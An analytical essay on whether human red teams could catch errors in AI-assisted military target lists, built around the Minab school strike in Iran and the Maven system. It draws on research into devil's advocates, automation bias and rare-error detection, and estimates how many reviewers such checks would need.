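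These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The people who blame analysts are explaining how the record came to be wrong, and they are almost certainly right. Bloomberg's sources are explaining why nobody caught the mistake before the strike, and the software could have contributed to that failure without malfunctioning. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If that is right, some staff were relying on a check that nobody was responsible for making. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind targets. The headline of Erfan's article, that the Pentagon blames AI, overstates the findings it summarises.

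Several things remain unknown about the software's role:

- Whether Maven proposed or ranked this building. It suggested targets, supplied coordinates and set priorities for the campaign, The Washington Post reports, but a former senior defence official would be surprised if this site wasn't already on a list.
- Whether the people approving the target in Maven could see how old the intelligence was.
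- Whether a language model summarised anything about the site. Anthropic's Claude was working with Maven at the time.

So Minab is a fair test of red-teaming for target lists that software has assembled from human records. It is a much weaker test for lists of people whom software has scored, where a red team may have no website to check.

### What a red team would have found

The red team would have started by asking who last saw military activity at the building, and who would know if it were civilian. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that imagery and initial intelligence are only the start of checking a target. In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, he says the questions that should follow include whether the place is still military and whether civilians are inside.

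The quickest check was to spend a minute or two entering the coordinates in an online map, which labelled the building as a school. Searching for the school's name would have led to its website, which had plenty of information about pupils, teachers and administrators. Reuters (2026) reports that archived copies of the site place the school next to a Guards compound. A reviewer who could read Persian would therefore have learned in one sitting that there was a school and that it was separate from the base. An Iranian business directory also listed the school.

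Next, the team could have compared satellite images from different years. The 2013 image shows one compound, and the 2016 image shows a fence and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch, playground markings and lines where pupils assemble. An image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, appears to show many people playing in the yard. An analyst with access to the archive could probably have made the comparison in an hour or two.

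A team that could search every intelligence tool, including those with no link to MIDB, might also have found the 2019 note. The public evidence was enough without it, and the whole check would have taken no more than a morning.

Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because the journalists who assembled the evidence already knew they were looking for a school. Adversarial review partly makes up for the reviewer's lack of that knowledge by having them assume the building is civilian and look for proof that it is.

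Questioning the assumption might have helped more than a new photograph. The Decoder cites a report that the imagery behind the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The playground had been visible for at least a year by then. If the report is right, the imagery already showed a school, and anyone who looked at it saw what they expected to see from reading the file.

### The building or the base

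A red team could still have missed the school if the entry it reviewed was for the whole base. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the commentator dolos guesses that the entire compound had a single number in MIDB, with several aim points inside it, and that planners put one of them on the building before it became a school. The plan would then have gone unused until the war. This speculation would fit the evidence, reported in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, that precision missiles hit several buildings at the base.

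In that case the entry would have been mostly correct. The Guards' navy was still using other buildings on the block, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target. A reviewer asked to disprove that Minab had a naval base would have found recent evidence of one and cleared the entry. To catch the mistake, the team would have had to challenge every aim point separately, which takes much more work. If the building had its own entry as a factory, as the *Post*'s first source suggests, the team's task was simpler.

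Proof that the building was a school would not have ruled out military use either. Ten days after the strike, Hegseth alleged that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals. A commander could have raised the same suspicion about this building, and the red team should have taken it seriously enough to ask for evidence. No such evidence has become public. Without it, the team's finding would have been "remove", or at least "needs new evidence". Either finding should have kept the building off the list for the first day, when missiles struck it on a Saturday morning, at the start of the Iranian school week.

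### When it could have acted

A red team that regularly collected doubts from analysts could have copied the note from one system to the other by hand as early as 2019, or at any later review of the building.

The weeks before the war were probably the best remaining opportunity to catch the error. Central Command was already reviewing targets, and planners were adding hundreds of locations to the list. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At 15 minutes each, checking 1,000 targets against online maps and one recent image would take 250 hours, or about three working days for ten people. That check could have caught an error as plain as the one at Minab, though it would miss subtler ones.

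The final review, 24 to 48 hours before a strike, was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Former military leaders told Albergotti that reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did. Without the comparison, reviewers had little reason to become suspicious and ask for it.

After that, a red team could have done little. The Kabul review recommended putting a devil's advocate in the strike cell, but one might have had nothing to challenge here, because a Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners have already chosen and there may have been no live video of the school.

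A red team's chance of preventing the strike would have depended above all on how it chose which entries to examine. Suppose a team that examined the school's entry had a 95 per cent chance of recognising the school and, if it did, an 80 per cent chance of getting the building removed from the list. The team would have had a 76 per cent chance of preventing the strike if it examined every entry, but only about 15 per cent if it had time for one entry in five, chosen at random. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but the gap is large under most plausible assumptions.

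The team could have improved its chances of stopping the strike by starting with buildings whose military use nobody had confirmed in years, especially those next to ordinary streets. If it had started with launchers and aircraft, as the staff did, it would probably still have been reviewing those when the war began.

### Would anyone have listened?

The sceptical case is that Central Command already had warnings and commanders overrode them, so they would have overridden a red team too. That argument is easier to judge if we separate failures to detect the problem from failures to respond to it.

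| Opportunity | Did anyone detect the problem? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note, 2019 | Yes | The note never reached the target database |
| Later reviews of the building | No | Reviewers left the old description in place |
| No-strike list | No | The list was out of date |
| Database warnings | Partly: they concerned old data, not a school | Commanders went ahead without updating it |
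| Use of Maven | No | Some staff expected a check that it did not perform |

Bryant told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date and that work on updating it stopped after the Pentagon cut the civilian-harm staff.

The two signals failed for different reasons. The 2019 note was specific, but the people who chose the targets never saw it, and there is no sign that a commander read it and decided to strike anyway. Commanders did receive the database warnings, but as far as is known, these concerned only the age of the information. A commander who heeded them would have had to delay a large part of the list while analysts updated it, without knowing whether any entry was wrong.

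A red team would have told a named officer that this building was a school, and attached a photograph and a web page. Accepting the objection would have meant dropping one target of apparently minor importance. Probably few commanders would have refused.

That answers the sceptics only if somebody had time to prepare an objection. Commanders who wouldn't wait for required updates might not have waited for a red team either. They could also have accepted the objections that arrived before the war began and struck everything else. It would then have mattered a great deal whether unreviewed entries counted as cleared or as not yet ready to strike.

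Ordinary verification is a cheaper alternative to a red team. Intelligence officers are already expected to verify a target with newer imagery when the DIA's data is old. If somebody had done that properly at Minab, a new team would have been unnecessary, which is a good argument for funding ordinary verification first. But staff had reviewed this building several times and left the record unchanged, which suggests that another review with the same instructions could have ended the same way.

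The red team would also have needed discipline. If it had run out of time and just sent commanders a list of several hundred targets with a note that the intelligence was old, it would have repeated the warning they had already bypassed.

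## Does adversarial review catch errors that ordinary review misses?

No public trial has measured whether a red team catches more wrong entries on a target list than ordinary reviewers do. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on devil's advocates, intelligence analysts, people who check a computer's answers, and people who search for rare objects. They suggest that telling reviewers to object achieves little by itself. Reviewers seem to do better when they can see the underlying evidence, judge it before they see the machine's answer, sincerely disagree, and later learn whether they were right.

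A direct trial would be fairly easy to design. Researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same list with known errors, the same files and the same amount of time. They would tell one group to confirm that each entry meets the requirements and the other to look for reasons why it is wrong. Then they would compare the groups' miss rates (the share of wrong entries that reviewers pass) and false-alarm rates (the share of correct entries that they flag).

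The share of wrong entries that reviewers catch and the share of correct entries they flag both matter, because people told to object may object more often without getting better at telling wrong entries from correct ones. Suppose a list has 1,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong. Ordinary reviewers catch 40 of the wrong entries and also flag 45 correct ones, while a red team catches 60 of the wrong entries. If the red team also flags only 45 correct entries, it is better at spotting errors. If it flags about 115, then on the model psychologists normally use for such judgements, it is only more willing to object. A commander might accept 70 more false alarms to catch 20 more errors, but could get the same result by telling the existing staff to flag entries more readily.

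### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Psychologists have studied devil's advocates for decades, mostly in business decisions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with expert advice that nobody challenged.

*Uncovering hidden profiles*, by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, describes a later experiment that comes closer to intelligence work. Teams had to solve a mystery, and each member had a clue that nobody else had. In some teams, one member was assigned to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning. Roberto (2012) reports that those teams did much better than the rest, although the researchers didn't watch the assigned questioners at work and so can't say what they did that helped.

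These results compare a devil's advocate with no critic. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether an assigned critic is as useful as a sincere one. Nemeth's account of the first experiment appears in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much to pay the victim of an accident. The messages they saw from one another were all scripted. Every participant favoured a low payment, and in some groups one member seemed to argue for a high one. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked the member to argue for it.

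Although the arguments were identical, people who faced a sincere dissenter went on to list thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting the view they already held.

In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, 2001) tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and each participant then proposed solutions. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions, but none of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference. This included the advocate who believed the argument, because the others knew that the experimenter had assigned the role.

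The pattern also held in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), which tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. Combining the two can also help. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups made a series of investment decisions. Only the groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate became less inclined to persist with a losing choice.

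Whether a reviewer objects out of conviction or under orders matters more for some errors in a target list than for others. Nemeth measured how widely people thought and how many solutions they proposed, not whether they spotted a false claim. At Minab, a reviewer would have produced a photograph of a playground, which is equally good evidence whatever the reviewer's motive. In Kabul, a critic had only the same video to reinterpret, and the strike team might well have discounted an objection because raising it was the critic's job. Many objections to a scored list would also reinterpret the same evidence, for example by pointing out that a man's calls would fit a paramedic as well as a fighter.

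A more encouraging result for red teams comes from Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, who gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem that they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one, while groups that began in disagreement found it significantly more often, even when no member had started with the correct answer. So a reviewer who wrongly suspects that a building is a school might still lead the staff to discover that it is a clinic.

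### Structured techniques for analysts

Intelligence agencies have their own method for making analysts consider that they may be wrong. In the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, an analyst draws a grid with possible explanations along the top and evidence down the side. The analyst rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, then adds up only the poor fits. The explanation with the fewest poor fits is supposed to be the most likely.

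This rule can produce badly wrong rankings. Suppose that four of five reports fit a barracks very well and the fifth clearly contradicts it, so the barracks hypothesis scores −2. The same reports contain almost no evidence about whether the building is a clinic, apart from one slight mismatch, so the clinic hypothesis scores −1. The method ranks the clinic first, although most of the evidence points to a barracks. A red team that counted only reasons for doubt would make the same mistake.

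*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a controlled test with 50 analysts. Half learned and used the technique, and the others worked however they liked. All of them estimated how likely a detained man was to belong to each of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man (such as his languages and clothing), and how common each trait was in each tribe.

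Analysts who used the technique gave estimates that were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for analysts who didn't use it and 33 for random guesses. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that the technique helped. Analysts who used it were much better at recognising which facts were informative, but their estimates were no more accurate. Taken together, six experiments on the technique show little or no benefit.

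The tribe problem is unusually similar to reviewing a list like Lavender's. In both, the analyst uses personal traits to infer whether someone belongs to a group, and has to allow for how common members of that group are. If anything, the experiment was easier, because its participants had the true percentages and could assume that the man's answers were honest.

Analysts may also need less correcting than the technique assumes. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets who tackled similar problems, about two-thirds weighed the evidence both for and against each explanation. Almost all of them changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed. Of the nine people who counted only the evidence against each explanation, three did so. Nine is a small group, but the result suggests that a team whose purpose is to find contradictions should also weigh them against the rest of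 the file.

A simpler remedy helped the 50 analysts more. Their four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent but usually came to far more. Scaling them down removed 35 per cent of the average error, and averaging the corrected estimates across all the analysts brought the reduction to 61 per cent. Part of this is arithmetic, since averaging shrinks the error even of random guesses. But averaging also improved the ranking of the four tribes, which it didn't do for random guesses, and most of the reduction in error came from combining two or three people's estimates. A command could therefore ask two or three reviewers to estimate separately how likely an entry is to be wrong, and average their answers. This would be adversarial only in that it might expose a disagreement.

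### Checking a machine's answer

A reviewer of a machine-generated list usually starts from a label or score. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to this kind of advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

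Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Random advice would contradict a person about half the time, so participants probably switched in nearly half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed with them. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch on an AI's advice, at an estimated 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

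Many participants had good reason to change their answers on an AI's advice. In practice rounds with no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 aircraft right out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Participants who had done well in practice were less likely to switch. Those with a perfect score switched on an AI's advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every practice aircraft wrong.

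Future officers seem to do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture gave the right answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from an AI about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, switching answers nearly twice as often for one that had been extensively tested as for one still in training. But the comparison can't show that military education made the difference, partly because the public had taken the test three years earlier.

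Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that distrust of machines is the more common problem. That figure seems too high, because only about half of the recommendations were correct, so people would have had to reject nine out of ten correct ones. The count probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

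People can reject good information, though. In Crootof's account of the USS *Vincennes*, the crew trusted a wrong label from the combat system. Kahn and colleagues write instead that the system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew overrode it under stress. In both accounts, the ship had the information it needed. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, a red-team reviewer whose only task was to doubt the machine could have made things worse. The reviewer's task should be to challenge the decision to attack, whether it came from a person or a machine.

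The experiment probably makes real reviewers look better than they are. Its participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting officer often sees the yellow box first. In the easier half of the rounds, participants could check the answer against a picture, but membership of an armed group isn't visible. They had 7 to 10 seconds to decide, which is not far from the 20 seconds per name that an Israeli officer described. However, Kahn and colleagues think that such reports were probably wrong and that the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept mattered more.

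The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice. It could not test whether they fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. That is closer to what reportedly happened before the Minab strike, when some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and it didn't. This risk may be greatest with consistently accurate systems. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people wrongly defer to automation more often when it is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

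Deference may also depend on the interface. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) includes the abstract of a study in which people's trust in military AI varied with what they thought was at stake and with the information the interface gave them. Results from tests with aircraft silhouettes may not apply to a command's own system, so the command would have to test its reviewers on that system.

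### When errors are rare

Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, people searching images for an object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained it, and 30 per cent of the time when one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. On a list of 1,000 entries with ten errors, a miss rate of 30 per cent would let three through.

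The low-prevalence effect occurs even in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and most attempts to reduce it have failed, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. One cause is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and start to do so too quickly, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. Another is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for objects that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare ones to wandering attention.

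*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve detection of rare objects, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to slow down. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts in which the objects were common and telling them after each answer whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms.

This evidence applies best to quick checks, such as a glance at an image or a short search for a name. A red-team member who spends an hour tracing the sources of one report is doing a very different task, and nobody has measured the effect there. Errors may also be more common on target lists than positive cases are in cancer screening and baggage checks. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of positive cases in those settings well below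 1 per cent, whereas the Israeli army's own sample suggested that about 10 per cent of the names on Lavender's list were wrong. The higher rate should help reviewers, but perhaps not by much, since untrained people in the laboratory can miss 40 per cent of objects that appear one time in ten.

Ranking a list makes its errors easier to miss. If the scores are at all accurate, errors are rarest among the highest-ranked entries, which commanders are likely to strike first. A reviewer who works down from the top may see dozens of correct entries before the first wrong one, and by then be approving them out of habit. Shuffling the entries and hiding their ranks would avoid this. Starting with the entries most likely to be wrong would also help, because reviewers would find errors often enough to stay alert.

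An adversarial instruction might also help here by keeping reviewers attentive, which is not the reason its supporters usually give. Reviewers' attention can drift while they wait for an anomaly to appear, but they have a task to complete for every entry if they must write down the most likely way it could be wrong and then look for evidence of that error. This effect seems plausible but is untested.

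### What the reviewers would need

Access to the raw evidence is probably the most important condition. In rounds where Horowitz and Kahn gave participants less time and hid more of the aircraft, participants changed their answers on an AI's advice 3 or 4 percentage points more often. A reviewer who sees only that a man scores seven out of ten is in a worse position than any of those participants, because the reviewer has no evidence to check. The experiments on pooled clues suggest that reviewers should also have different sources, since people who have all read the same file can argue at length without learning anything new.

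Reviewers should also write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias that favours designs which make people verify an output independently. According to the same review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding may make people trust a wrong answer more. Explaining why the software chose a target is therefore no substitute for hiding its choice from reviewers until they have recorded their own judgement.

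Reviewers who judge a target before seeing the machine's label may still be biased. In experiments on decisions about strikes, people tended to assume that unknown bystanders in a combat zone were enemies. A reviewer shown an unlabelled picture of a building near a front line may therefore assume it is military. Reviewers who list what a building could be should have to include at least one civilian use.

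Sincere disagreement is harder to arrange because a commander cannot order anyone to hold an opinion, but a command can look for disagreement that already exists. If three people review an entry separately and one doubts it, that person should write the objection and defend it. Nemeth's results suggest that this would be more effective than appointing a critic after everyone has agreed, and it would add little work if several people are reviewing the entry anyway.

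Wartime staffs may find feedback the hardest condition to meet. If a red team clears an entry and the strike kills civilians, the team may never hear of it, because investigations are slow and many deaths go unexamined. If the team gets an entry removed, usually nobody learns whether the objection was right, because the building wasn't struck and the staff has moved on to other work. The feedback that does arrive will also be skewed, since a destroyed clinic gets attention but a rocket store spared by a mistaken objection may not, unless somebody fires the rockets. A command could get some of the missing feedback by rechecking disputed entries when new intelligence comes in, and by planting a few known errors for the red team to find.

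### Can opposition become a ritual?

A group that has to object every day may start objecting out of routine, and everyone else may learn to ignore it. Nemeth's explanation of why devil's advocates fail makes this a serious worry. Colleagues know the critic is playing a part and can't be persuaded to change position, so they stop engaging with the argument. Nemeth counts red-teaming among the attempts to improve on devil's advocacy, and thinks they often lack authenticity too.

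Sincere critics can also fail to persuade. Henry Wallich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve in the 1970s, lamented that his repeated dissents over inflation had stopped having any effect, according to Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates*. From 1587 to 1983, the Catholic Church had an official devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who sincerely thought her a fraud, to make the case against her. The Church heard him out and decided his argument was irrelevant.

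A red team for target lists has an advantage over all of these critics because it doesn't have to object. The Church's advocate opposed every candidate, so his opposition gave no information about any one of them. A red team can clear an entry, and if it has just cleared forty, its objection to the next one deserves attention. The search itself may also convince the reviewer. Someone who has spent two hours looking for any recent sign of soldiers at a barracks, and found none, probably doubts the entry sincerely, whatever the original orders were.

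Commands could also rotate the job or give it to two people at a time. Chief Learning Officer recommends both and cites research in which two dissenters had more influence on a group than one.

This is a good reply as long as reviewers have time to investigate. Reviewers with several hundred entries to get through in a day won't study any one of them long enough to form a conviction, and they will be tempted to write "intelligence may be out of date" and move on. A command could check for this by sampling the team's objections and seeing whether each one gives a reason specific to its target.

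## Can people review lists as fast as machines produce them?

People cannot review every target that software can propose, but they may not need to, because armed forces strike far fewer targets than their systems can generate. On plausible assumptions about review times, a few dozen people could have done a basic check of every target that US forces planned in advance and struck in Iran. A thorough review would have taken much longer, and staff would have had to do most of it before the war began.

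### Targets proposed, approved and struck

Published figures on AI targeting count different things. Software and staff generate nominations, commanders approve some of them, and forces strike some of those. A red team would have far more work if it examined every nomination than if it examined only the targets commanders were about to strike.

The best-known Israeli figure measures how many targets were generated. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli army until January 2023, said in an interview that year that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new machine produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. Journalists have generally taken this machine to be the Gospel. Kochavi added that the army attacked about half of those targets. The figure of 37,000 names for Lavender is a total rather than a daily rate.

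The largest figures for Maven describe its capacity. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, put this at around 1,000 targets a day before Maven included language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. These figures match an unnamed official's estimate, reported in Manson's book and repeated by CSIS, that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. Together, they imply about 100 targets a day without either technology. "Processing" a target could mean anything from detecting a vehicle to preparing a complete strike, so the 5,000 may not all be nominations ready for a commander.

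In practice, staffs have used Maven more slowly. From 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian forces for Ukraine to attack. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the corps passed Ukraine 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

The figures for Iran count targets struck. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after one month. US Central Command's (CENTCOM) own count reached that number about a week later. It was more than 11,000 on 28 March in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), 12,300 a few days later in Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026), and more than 13,000 on 6 April, the 38th day of the war, in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That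 is an average of about 340 a day.

The pace varied widely around that average. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* gives a total of close to 2,000 after roughly 100 hours, so about half the targets hit in the first four days were hit on the first day. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalled a total of about 6,000 after ten days. If that is right, US forces were striking more than 600 targets a day between those two counts, but only about 220 a day by early April.

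General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, according to Free Press Journal's *US hits over 13000 targets 13 American troops killed in Iran war*. That leaves up to 9,000 that staff had planned in advance, or about 240 a day.

Much less is public about approvals. Neither government has published how many nominations its commanders refused, or how long anyone spent on each one. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that outsiders would need to know how long the military spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target to judge whether its vetting is adequate. Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 found six points in the decision cycle where people had been involved. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points and reducing them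 to supervisors at a fourth.

Other accounts suggest that reviews are short but give no figure. An initially sceptical army officer who used Maven described clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a witness at the September 2026 hearing in Congress, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target package is "exceedingly small". The only specific figure comes from an Israeli officer, who said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. All the other review times below are assumptions.

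### How many reviewers a list needs

People cannot keep up with raw intelligence. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day's images from the company's satellites. Reviewing a target list takes much less work, because software or staff have already reduced the images to a set of entries, and the work grows only with the number of entries.

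The number of targets a team can review in a day is its total working hours divided by the hours each target takes. The Pentagon's 2022 plan was to eventually give each combatant command four red-team posts. Four reviewers on 12-hour shifts work 48 hours a day in total, so at half an hour per target they could review 96. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take 500 hours, or about 42 reviewers.

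The table applies the same calculation to other review times and volumes. It assumes 12-hour shifts and rounds up to whole people.

| Time per target | Targets four reviewers clear in a day | Reviewers for 340 a day (average struck in Iran) | Reviewers for 1,000 a day (first day) | Reviewers for 5,000 a day (Maven's claimed capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 8,640 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 15 minutes | 192 | 8 | 21 | 105 |
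| 30 minutes | 96 | 15 | 42 | 209 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 114 | 334 | 1,667 |

Whether people can keep up depends mostly on what counts as a review. One person could get through all 37,000 of Lavender's names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours at half an hour each. In either case, an army could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every target.

These staffing figures are somewhat low, because nobody can concentrate for 12 hours and people need days off. If each reviewer had two days off a week, the team of 42 would have to grow to 59. A target that contains several buildings, like the naval base at Minab, would also take longer to review.

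Even so, a team could keep up if it reviewed only the targets commanders intend to strike. At half an hour per target, ten reviewers could have kept pace with the average of 240 planned targets a day in Iran, and about 28 could have kept pace with all the strikes in the busy stretch after the first four days. The targeting cell that matched the performance of 2,000 people in army exercises had about 20 people. Adding 28 reviewers would more than double its size but still leave it far smaller than 2,000.

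A claim by Maven's developer, Palantir, makes the work per target look even smaller. In a clip in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. With 40-hour weeks, the time per target would have fallen from 52–104 person-hours to less than two and a half minutes. If that one person worked 12 hours every day, it would be about five minutes.

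Sankar was promoting a product, and the figures are suspiciously round. But if they are even roughly right, a command could spend four hours challenging each entry and still use less than a tenth of the labour that planning took in 2003. Anyone who accepts Sankar's figures would therefore find it hard to argue that review takes too much labour.

Planners in 2003 probably spent only part of those hours scrutinising targets. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven in its early years, has said that before such tools existed, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that also applied to the planners Sankar described, they had between an hour and a half and three hours to think about each target. Software has removed much of the drudgery, but that time for thought seems to have gone too.

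### Reviewing before the war

At four hours per target, a thorough review of a 13,000-target list would take 52,000 hours. One person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 29 years to finish it, and 58 people would need six months. To finish within the first 24 hours of a war, a command would need more than 4,300 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift.

No command could have reviewed all 13,000 Iranian targets in advance, because it didn't yet know about many of them. Excluding the 4,000 dynamic targets reduces the review time to at most 36,000 hours, and staff probably proposed some of the other 9,000 during the war as well. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that Maven can take in strike damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

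The first day's targets are the best place to start, because planners choose them before the war and forces strike them before anyone can learn from mistakes. If each target took four hours to review, 20 people working 40 hours a week could review 1,000 targets in five weeks.

Defense One argues that the Minab strike happened because Maven let staff move from proposing to selecting targets faster than people could validate them. That may describe the last days before the war well, but it doesn't explain the preceding years, when the building was already in the database and reviewers could have taken as long as they needed.

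Early reviews go out of date. If a team reviewed 9,000 buildings at an even pace over six months, and 5 per cent of such buildings changed use each year, about 110 would have changed use between their review and the end of the six months. The command would therefore need to check each target again briefly just before the strike, perhaps with one new image and a search of online maps.

Counting only working hours also leaves out time spent waiting. A reviewer may need only half an hour to decide that an entry needs a new photograph, but the photograph may take three days to arrive. If a team handles 240 entries a day and a fifth need new photographs, it will request 48 a day and, with a three-day wait, have about 144 entries on hold at any time. The supply of satellite and drone photographs may then limit the team more than the number of reviewers does.

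Strikes can surge without a surge in reviews. In Defense One's *Hegseth declares ‘decisive military victory’ in Iran* (2026), the defense secretary boasts of 800 targets struck on the night before the April ceasefire and says the strikes completely destroyed Iran's defense industry. Reviewing those targets at half an hour each would have kept 34 reviewers busy for 12 hours. But factories don't move, and the war had already lasted more than five weeks, so staff could have reviewed most of the targets well before that night.

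Dynamic targets are different because they arrive unevenly and may be gone before anyone can review them. At a briefing on 31 March, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Hegseth said that US forces had carried out 200 dynamic strikes the previous night, and explained that in such a strike the pilot receives a new target after taking off. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 100 hours, which nine reviewers could cover in a 12-hour night. But if 20 targets came up at once, two of them would wait an hour for a reviewer. By then, a mobile launcher could have left or fired. A red team usually has time for only a few hurried questions about these targets, unless it has reviewed them earlier.

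### Checking a random sample

If a command can't review every entry, it can review a random sample. This gives an estimate of how many errors the whole list contains, but it doesn't verify the entries that nobody reviewed.

Suppose a team draws 300 entries at random from a list of 13,000 and finds nothing wrong. If 130 entries on the list (1 per cent) were wrong, a sample of that size would still miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time. So the team can't confidently rule out an error rate of 1 per cent.

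A clean sample is weaker evidence if reviewers overlook errors. If they miss 40 per cent of the wrong entries they check, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 1.7 per cent, or roughly 215 wrong entries across the list. A sample of any size can mislead in this way if the reviewers rely on the same stale intelligence as the people who made the list.

Checking a sample will usually reveal that a list has many errors, but it can easily miss a single one. Suppose a team checks 100 entries chosen at random from a list of 1,000 and recognises every error it sees. If 50 entries are wrong, the team has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If ten are wrong, the chance is about 65 per cent. If the only wrong entry is a school, the chance is 10 per cent.

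A command could therefore check a sample from each batch, as factories do, and send the whole batch back if the sample contains too many errors. At four hours per entry, checking 100 entries would take 400 hours, compared with 4,000 for the full thousand. For this to work, the command has to set the error limit in advance. The Israeli army found that about one in ten of the names it sampled from Lavender was wrong, and then approved the list for general use.

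A list's average error rate can also hide a group of entries with a much higher rate. If 500 of the 13,000 entries were buildings with very old records, and a tenth of those were wrong, a random sample of 300 would include only 11 or 12 of these buildings and, on average, about one of the errors. If the team instead drew 100 entries from the old records alone, it would find about ten errors and know which group they came from.

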